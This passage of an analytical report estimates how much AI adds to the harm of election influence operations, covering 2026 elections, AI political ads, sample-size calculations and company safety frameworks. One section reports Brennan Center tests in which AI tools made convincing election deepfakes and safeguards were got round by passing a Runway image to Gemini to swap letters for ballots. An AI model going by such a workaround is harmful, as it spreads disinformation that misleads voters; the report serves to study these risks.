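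The figure of 23 describes some deepfakes, not the average one. Suppose AI made 1% of political posts. If every AI post drew 23 times the usual engagement, AI posts would receive 19% of all engagement. If only one in ten did and the rest drew the usual amount, they would receive about 3%. The most popular ordinary posts also do far better than the average, so a fair comparison would be between the top deepfakes and the top posts made without AI. Engagement also includes people who were laughing at a post or objecting to it. The figure is evidence that a fake can attract attention, but it does not show that anyone voted differently.

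The threats also changed during 2025. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, lists financial scams and attempts to reduce turnout or plant false information in chatbots' answers. The scams are mostly not influence operations.

### Bangladesh, Colombia and the Tibetan exile vote

In early 2026 Graphika, a company that tracks online influence networks, monitored operations around three elections and described AI as an essential part of the toolkit in each. Its evidence is much stronger for two of the elections than for the third.

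Before Bangladesh's election on 12 February, Facebook users shared AI-generated videos of invented or impersonated authority figures. In one, a retired Pakistani officer urged people not to vote for the Jamaat-e-Islami party. Others accused the election commission of filling ballot boxes in advance. Fact-checkers at Rumor Scanner determined that the two videos of authority figures Graphika describes were made with AI. Graphika did not measure how many people believed them.

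Also in February, Tibetans in exile voted for the leaders of their administration in India, a small contest with few outside observers. Tumblr accounts that Graphika linked with high confidence to Spamouflage posted AI-generated articles in English and Tibetan, and 103 accounts on X posted AI-generated cartoons of candidates. Graphika thinks AI most likely made the volume of fluent bilingual content possible. The people running the accounts may have needed AI for this, but the Chinese state employs many Tibetan speakers and has long published in Tibetan. Without AI, the operation might have used those speakers, or it might have considered the election too small to be worth their time.

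In Colombia, 176 fake accounts on X posted thousands of links before the parliamentary elections of 8 March, some attacking President Gustavo Petro and some supporting him. Stray code in the posts suggested that the operators had automated them with the programming language Go. Graphika acknowledges that it is inferring AI's help with the code from this evidence alone. Programmers were writing such scripts long before chatbots existed, so the Colombian case is not a confirmed use of AI.

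### Hungary, Bulgaria, Cyprus and Malta

*Four General Elections, Four Information Battlegrounds* (Cesarini, 2026) compares what EDMO's researchers found in the four EU countries that held general elections in the second quarter of 2026.

| Country | Use of AI | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Large amounts of AI content, mainly from networks aligned with the ruling party, Fidesz | Misleading edits of real footage, coordinated fake profiles, advertisers acting for others |
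| Bulgaria | Minor, apart from a smear campaign against a woman journalist | Nearly 49,000 Telegram posts from 42 coordinated channels |
| Cyprus | Synthetic audio laid over real footage | Selective editing, over 450 anonymous political advertisements, invented polling figures |
| Malta | Mass-produced images and videos mocking both main parties | Party advertisements that Google had labelled as entertainment or travel |

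Cesarini calls AI a defining feature of all four elections, but his account of Bulgaria does not support this. Pro-Kremlin channels there increased their output by 75% between February and March with little visible use of AI. Ordinary automation can also produce large volumes of posts.

Hungary's 2026 election is the closest thing to a large test of AI propaganda. Researchers found hundreds of TikTok accounts, all created in March 2026, on which AI personas attacked the opposition party, Tisza. One persona was an avatar of its leader, Péter Magyar, presented as having taken a truth serum. Russian networks ran their own campaigns against him. Magyar won and became prime minister. AI propaganda therefore did not keep Fidesz in power, but it may still have changed votes. Without it, Tisza might have won by more, or by less if voters resented the fakes.

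Researchers also saw only part of what circulated. Meta's research tool excludes pages and profiles below a certain number of followers, which hid 291 Bulgarian election posts. Those posts had more than 12 million views, an average of about 41,000 each. If operators use AI mainly to run many small accounts, such thresholds will hide more of their activity than if they used a few large pages.

### AI advertising in the US midterms

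In the US midterm elections of November 2026, the most visible use of AI was in open campaign advertising. Campaigns and political groups usually have to identify themselves in the ads they pay for, and they buy an audience instead of building one with fake accounts. These ads can still deceive viewers by presenting invented scenes as real. But they differ from covert operations in cost, audience and legal limits, so analysts should estimate the effects of the two separately.

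The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted ads that sponsors had made at least partly with AI. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains the method and gives the first two totals in the table. The October figures come from Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), and the last from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

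| Date of count | AI advertisements | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million |
| October 2026 | 220 | over $137 million |
| After the election | not given | $187 million |

The comparable figure for the 2024 election was $50,000. Staff found the advertisements through disclaimers, news reports, an advertising tracker and their own checks for signs of AI. They consider their total too low, because sponsors often do not disclose AI and some uses leave no trace. Of the 164 advertisements in September, 69% had no AI disclaimer. Staff may have missed more in 2024, when fewer people were looking. But even if they had found only a tenth of that year's spending, the increase by October would still be more than 270-fold.

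The dollar figures measure how much sponsors paid to broadcast advertisements containing AI, not how much AI added. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) puts total spending for the election cycle at over $7 billion by late October, so even the final $187 million was less than 3% of the total. Without AI, sponsors would presumably have spent most of this money on other advertisements. The 220 advertisements cost about $620,000 each to run on average. If AI cut the cost of producing each one from $50,000 to $5,000, the saving would have bought only about 7% more airtime.

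AI may have changed what political advertisements show more than what they cost. PolitiFact describes an advertisement against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, in which a lifelike AI copy of him called Jesus a "radical feminist". It was one of six AI advertisements that the group Citizens for Sanity released within days. An actor could have played Talarico, but viewers would have been more likely to notice that it wasn't him. Measuring this difference would require showing voters both the AI version and one with an actor.

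According to Deck, Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the AI advertisements. Republicans then lost heavily, and Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won his race. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology. The election results don't establish the headline's claim that the ads didn't sway voters. Parties that expect to lose may take more risks with their advertising, and sponsors spend most where races are close, so AI advertising could appear alongside defeats even if it won some votes. The results do make it unlikely that these advertisements gave Republicans a large advantage.

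### The Brennan Center's tests

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, tested whether popular AI tools would help someone deceive voters. It ran the main study between February and August 2026 and repeated some tests in October. A staff member describes the results in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

The researchers presented six chatbots with false claims, such as that voting machines were rigged, worded as an election denier would word them. All six consistently refused to endorse the claims, though they made some factual mistakes. The researchers then asked AI tools for deceptive images, audio and video, and every tool produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers uploaded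 the fakes and asked whether they were real, most chatbots gave the wrong answer, even about images they had made themselves.

Some safeguards were easy to get around. When the researchers asked a tool from the video company Runway to show someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary letters. They then gave the image to Google's Gemini, which replaced the letters with ballots. By October, ChatGPT was answering such requests with cartoons. Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta's AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April.

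These tests show that almost anyone could make fakes, but not how many people did or whether voters saw them. A person could also stage a picture of ballot stuffing without AI, using a box and some envelopes.

The information voters get from chatbots is a separate issue. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In one audit, 92% to 95% of answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate, with lower accuracy in Spanish. A wrong answer can cause someone to lose their vote, but it is harm from an influence operation only if an operator planted the error.

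### Why vote totals cannot settle it

Researchers who want to detect a small change in votes need very large groups. Suppose they randomly assign people to see or not see an operation's content, and about half of each group would vote for a given candidate anyway. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

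Here p is the share voting for the candidate and d is the difference between the groups. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point, n is about 3.9 million.

| Difference in vote share | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 3 points | 4,400 |

Detecting a shift of 0.1 points would be even harder in practice. Ballots are secret, so researchers would have to ask people how they voted, and some would not answer truthfully. If researchers assigned whole districts rather than individuals to each group, they would need more people, because neighbours tend to vote alike. Knowing how each person had intended to vote would reduce the number needed, to about 790,000 in each group if those intentions explained 80% of the variation in votes.

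Tiny effects can still decide elections. In the annulled Romanian vote, the candidate who qualified for the runoff in second place finished 2,740 votes ahead of third place out of more than nine million cast, a margin of 0.03 percentage points. An experiment to detect a change that small would need about 27 million people in each group, more than Romania's whole population.

Vote totals are weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, because nobody assigns voters to see propaganda at random. A country with more AI content may also have a closer race, a worse economy or a less popular government. Whether a result matched expectations is therefore poor evidence of whether AI affected it.

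### Designs that could work

Researchers could learn more by comparing AI content with other content and measuring opinions rather than votes, which takes far fewer people. Open campaign advertising is the easiest place to start, because campaigns can legally withhold advertisements from randomly chosen voters, as Acronym did in 2020. A campaign could show one group an AI advertisement, a second group the same script with actors and ordinary editing, and a third group neither. The gap between the first two groups would estimate what AI adds. Researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group to detect a gap of 0.05 standard deviations in opinion, and about 39,000 to detect a gap of 0.02. The results would not translate directly into votes, and a campaign's advertisements differ from a covert operator's posts, but the experiment would replace guesses about whether AI makes a message more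 convincing with measurements.

Researchers cannot run such trials with covert propaganda, but a platform that has just found an operation could hide its posts from a random half of users while staff finish their investigation. The platform would otherwise have left the posts visible to everyone during that time. Surveys of both halves would then show the effect of continued exposure. However, this exposure may last only a few days and follow months of earlier posts.

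Platforms could also stagger takedowns. Suppose an operation runs separate networks in 20 regions, and staff need ten days to remove them all. If they removed two networks a day in random order, researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare opinions in regions where the posts had stopped with those where they had not. This would work only if opinions changed quickly once the posts stopped. Accounts may also reappear after takedowns, as they did on TikTok in Hungary, so researchers would need to measure what people saw as well as when staff removed the accounts.

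Staggered takedowns measure the effect of a whole operation. To isolate AI's part, researchers would have to stagger takedowns of operations that used AI and operations that didn't, matched by audience, size and subject. If removing the AI operations changed opinions by 0.03 standard deviations on average and removing the others changed them by 0.02, AI would account for a third of the AI operations' effect.

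Researchers have no time to plan an experiment when a fake appears without warning, as the Slovak recording did. A standing panel of voters would help, because researchers could ask the same people every week how they intended to vote and, after a fake appeared, ask who had heard it. People who heard it would still differ from those who did not, but both groups' earlier answers would show how their voting intentions had differed before it appeared.

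Existing records may contain accidental experiments too. The company that placed the fake Biden calls made fewer than half the calls the organiser wanted. If it worked through the list in no particular order, researchers could use public turnout records to compare the people it called with those it did not call. The groups are large enough to detect a change in turnout of about 1.8 percentage points. This would measure the harm done by the call, not the share attributable to AI, because an impersonator could have recorded the same message.

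## Combining the parts into one estimate

Total harm from persuasion is the number of influence operations times their average reach times the persuasion effect. Suppose that, without AI, 50 operations would each reach 16,000 people and persuade one in 800 of them, for a total of 1,000 people persuaded. The 50 and the 16,000 are invented, but one in 800 is the estimate from field experiments on campaign contact shortly before a general election.

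AI can change each of the three quantities, and a multiplier expresses each change. An operations multiplier of 1.1 means that 55 operations run instead of 50. The comparison is always with what operators would otherwise do, so if a hired writer would have reached just as many readers, the reach multiplier is 1. The combined estimate is:

harm with AI = harm without AI × operations multiplier × reach multiplier × persuasion multiplier

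If the product of the three multipliers is M, the attributable fraction is 1 − 1/M. This is the earlier formula for exposed operations, with M as the relative risk.

### An illustrative case

The table gives a low, a central and a high value for each multiplier, and where each value comes from.

| Multiplier | Low | Central | High | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | All three invented |
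| Reach | 1.0 | 1.09 | 1.55 | DCWeekly's 2.4-fold rise in output, combined with invented elasticities of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Persuasion | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Low: GPT-3 articles against real propaganda, leaving out two that missed the point. Central: the survey of DCWeekly's readers. High: four chatbots against a short video of a teacher |

Multiplying each column gives three very different answers.

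| Scenario | M | People persuaded | Added by AI | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.90 | 900 | −100 | −11% |
| Central | 1.20 | 1,199 | 199 | 17% |
| High | 3.49 | 3,488 | 2,488 | 71% |

These fractions apply only to operations that use AI. If those operations do half the harm, the central estimate for all influence operations is about 8%.

An analyst can see which input affects the range most by changing one multiplier at a time and holding the other two at their central values.

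| Multiplier changed | Fraction at its low value | Fraction at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 8% | 39% |
| Reach | 9% | 41% |
| Persuasion | 7% | 44% |

The persuasion multiplier widens the overall range slightly more than any other part. Its high value comes from paid survey participants who chatted with a bot, so it does not suit an operation that only publishes posts. For such an operation, fixing the multiplier at 1.0 would narrow the overall range from between −11% and 71% to between 0% and 57%. The operations multiplier has a slightly smaller effect, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Nobody has counted the operators who would not have started without AI, so the true value could lie outside the range.

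### From three scenarios to a simulation

The low and high scenarios assume all three multipliers are at their extremes together. A Monte Carlo simulation drops that assumption by picking a random value for each multiplier, calculating the result, and repeating this thousands of times. Suppose half of the picks for each multiplier are spread evenly between its low and central values, and the other half evenly between its central and high values.

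| Method | Lower end | Middle | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three scenarios | −11% | 17% | 71% |
| Simulation, multipliers independent | 3% | 32% | 56% |
| Simulation, multipliers move together | −8% | 17% | 69% |

For the simulations, the range contains 90% of the results and the middle figure is the median. When the multipliers are independent, the range narrows because all three are rarely extreme at once. The median nearly doubles because each multiplier can rise much further above its central value than fall below it, and one high multiplier is enough to raise the product. Nearly four in five results are above 17%, so the "central" scenario was a cautious estimate, although it looked neutral.

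The ranges should come from a better source than one analyst's guesses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends asking several experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again before anyone combines the results. As a check, the researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. They also intend the method to cover manipulation, but have tested it mainly on cyberattacks, where experts have more evidence from past losses.

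### When the inputs are correlated

If the multipliers always move together, the result can be negative or reach 69%. Some correlation is likely because a better model could bring in new operators and also make each one more persuasive. An analyst who overrates or underrates AI will also probably err in the same direction on all three multipliers.

Other links between the parts lower the estimate. An operator who uses AI to post ten times as often may lose accounts to the platform's spam filters or bore its readers. New operators often have few followers, so applying a reach multiplier measured on established operations would overstate their reach.

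A study of cyberattacks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), avoids this mistake by giving the extra attacks that AI makes possible their own success rate, rather than the average for all attackers. An estimate for influence operations could likewise calculate the harm from newcomers and from established operators separately. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes keeping the historical figures for every stage that AI does not affect and replacing the rest one stage at a time. If an operation uses AI just to translate, an analyst would change only the figures for its foreign-language audience.

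### Rare successes and absolute harm

Most operations persuade almost nobody, but a few could persuade many people. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year, without AI, that one operation persuades 100,000 people, perhaps because mainstream media repeat its story. If AI raises that chance to 2%, it adds an average of 1,000 persuaded people a year, about five times the 199 it adds through ordinary operations in the central scenario.

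This harm would barely show up in the record. The chance of five years passing without such a success is 90% with AI and 95% without it, so a quiet five years is very weak evidence that AI has made no difference. The median wouldn't reflect the harm either, because most years have no such success. An analyst should therefore also report the average harm and the chance of a very large success.

The attributable fraction also doesn't measure how many people are harmed. In field experiments on ballot measures, campaign contact changed about three votes in 100, which is 24 times the effect in general elections. If the same 50 operations were that effective, they would persuade 24,000 people without AI, and the central multipliers would add 4,776. AI's share would still be 17%. Errors in the baseline cancel out of the fraction but not out of the number of people harmed, so the fraction can be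 precise even when the total is almost unknown.

### Common errors

Four errors are common, and each leaves a visible sign.

| Error | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting output as harm | The estimate stops at posts, articles or accounts | DCWeekly's extra articles suggest that AI accounts for 58%, but with an elasticity of 0.1 it accounts for only 8% of reach |
| Comparing with nothing | The comparison group saw no message at all | GPT-3 propaganda raised agreement by 19 points compared with no article, but by four points less than the original propaganda |
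| Double counting | Shares for separate causes add up to more than the combined share, or one change raises two multipliers | In the high scenario, the separate shares for operations, reach and persuasion add up to 102%, but the combined share is 71% |
| Treating no evidence as no effect | A claim of "no evidence of impact" comes without the smallest effect the study could have detected | Five years without a major success |

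The easiest error to make is comparing AI-written messages with no message, because persuasion studies normally use a control group that sees none. Double counting is harder to spot. Suppose an operation with 10,000 readers uses AI to publish in Swahili and gains another 10,000, doubling its audience. If an analyst records the Swahili edition as a second operation and also doubles the reach per operation, the model multiplies the two doublings and shows a fourfold rise. The methodology for cyber risk avoids this by leaving out any step whose failure an earlier step already covers.

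Treating a lack of evidence as proof of no effect is an error, and so is assuming the worst because good measurements are lacking. An estimate that uses the high value of every multiplier makes the second error. A wide range describes what researchers know better than either zero or 71%.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares a world with no significant use of AI to one in which every attacker uses it fully. This comparison is sensible for future planning. But for influence operations, it would overstate the harm that AI adds today if many operators use AI badly or do not use it yet.

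### How marginal estimates enter safety frameworks

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too risky. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the company's main framework. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework now focuses on risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

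"Net new" is a marginal test that would be hard for influence operations to meet, because they existed long before AI and, in the central scenario, AI adds to the harm without creating a new kind. They also tend to work slowly, and the harm is hard to measure. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called OpenAI's argument for its decision "entirely unpersuasive". Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

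OpenAI has since returned to persuasion in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as a systemic risk. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for its other three categories (cyberattacks, weapons such as biological agents, and loss of control over a model) but not yet for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release often suits this risk better than testing beforehand.

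A good argument for monitoring is that most of the harm depends on an operator's accounts and audience, which no test of a model can measure. But monitoring cannot replace an estimate, because it misses the use of open-weight models and seldom shows what operators would have done without AI. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, but it gives no such baseline for manipulation.

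Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The version in force since April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026) still describes the threshold as exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings over the course of interactions with people, and if this could reasonably cause additional harm on a severe scale. A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI.

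This threshold covers people who talk to the model, but it does not clearly cover the more common case in which an operator asks a model for 50 posts and publishes them through fake accounts. Google DeepMind's baseline can also change. When it decides whether to release a model that has reached a threshold, it may also consider what other public models can do, on the grounds that a release adds little risk if a similar model with weaker safeguards is already available.

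Google DeepMind has some experimental evidence for its threshold. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told models to manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour, for instance in simulated investments and in choices between dietary supplements, and compared the results with a group that had no contact with AI. The models were least effective on health, and success on one subject did not predict success on another. This is a reason not to use one persuasion multiplier for every kind of operation, since a value from a survey about tuition fees may be badly wrong for rumours about a war.

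The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of evidence, finds clear persuasion effects in experiments but little evidence of them at scale. This supports a laboratory persuasion effect well above zero but barely constrains the multipliers for operations and reach.

### Small increases that add up

Comparing each new model only with those already available can hide growth in the total risk, because small increases compound. Suppose companies accept a 5% increase in harm from each new model, and every model adds that much. After ten models, the harm is 63% higher than at the start, though no single release exceeded the limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, calls this "risk creep".

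*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers the problem worst for open-weight models, which stay in the baseline permanently because nobody can recall them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if companies take into account the risks they expect from competitors' future models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

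The usual reply is to compare every model with a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023. In the example, a company that allowed at most a 50% rise over the fixed baseline would have to stop before the ninth model, which would bring the total rise to 55%. According to the Forum's survey of company frameworks, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model's risk, before it considered safeguards. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared their models with the tools already available.

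One drawback of a fixed baseline is that a company may hold back a model while its competitors release theirs. Refusing to release the ninth model does not undo the harm from the first eight, and if a rival releases an equivalent one, total harm rises anyway. The Forum doubts that companies could keep to a fixed standard for long unless the whole industry, or an international agreement, adopted it.

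A simple comparison with 2023 would also attribute to AI the effects of unrelated changes, such as the later American cuts to investigations. An analyst can avoid this by comparing the actual harm today with the harm operators would do if they had only the tools of 2023 but faced today's platforms and investigators. This is the right comparison, but it gets harder to make every year as fewer operators work without AI.

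A company could report both baselines because they help answer different questions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) argues that companies or regulators need to set a tolerable level of total risk before they judge any single increase. Nobody has proposed such a level for influence operations in terms of people persuaded or voters kept at home, and the wide range in the example shows how hard it would be to tell whether the total had exceeded it.

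The total can also fall, since the reach multiplier could drop even as models improved if platforms found fake accounts faster. An estimate made at release therefore goes out of date, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a comparison at that point does not settle how much harm a model could later cause.

The same framework recommends the strictest checks for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well below them. This makes sense for dangers that only the strongest models pose, but it fits persuasion less well. The open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinions about two thirds as much as Claude Sonnet 5 in the survey that compared them, and many operators can fill a Telegram channel using a model far weaker than the best.

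### Judging someone else's estimate

A reader can test a published figure for the harm AI adds by asking:

- What outcome does it measure, in which population and over what period?
- What would the operators have done without AI, and does "without AI" mean without one model or without any?
- Which inputs did researchers measure, and which did they assume?
- Do the measurements come from operations like the ones in question, or from something easier to study, such as paid conversations with a chatbot?
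- Which input changes the answer most, and do the inputs move together?
- How many people does the fraction represent, and does the total allow for a rare large success?
- If the finding is "no effect", how large an effect could the study have missed?
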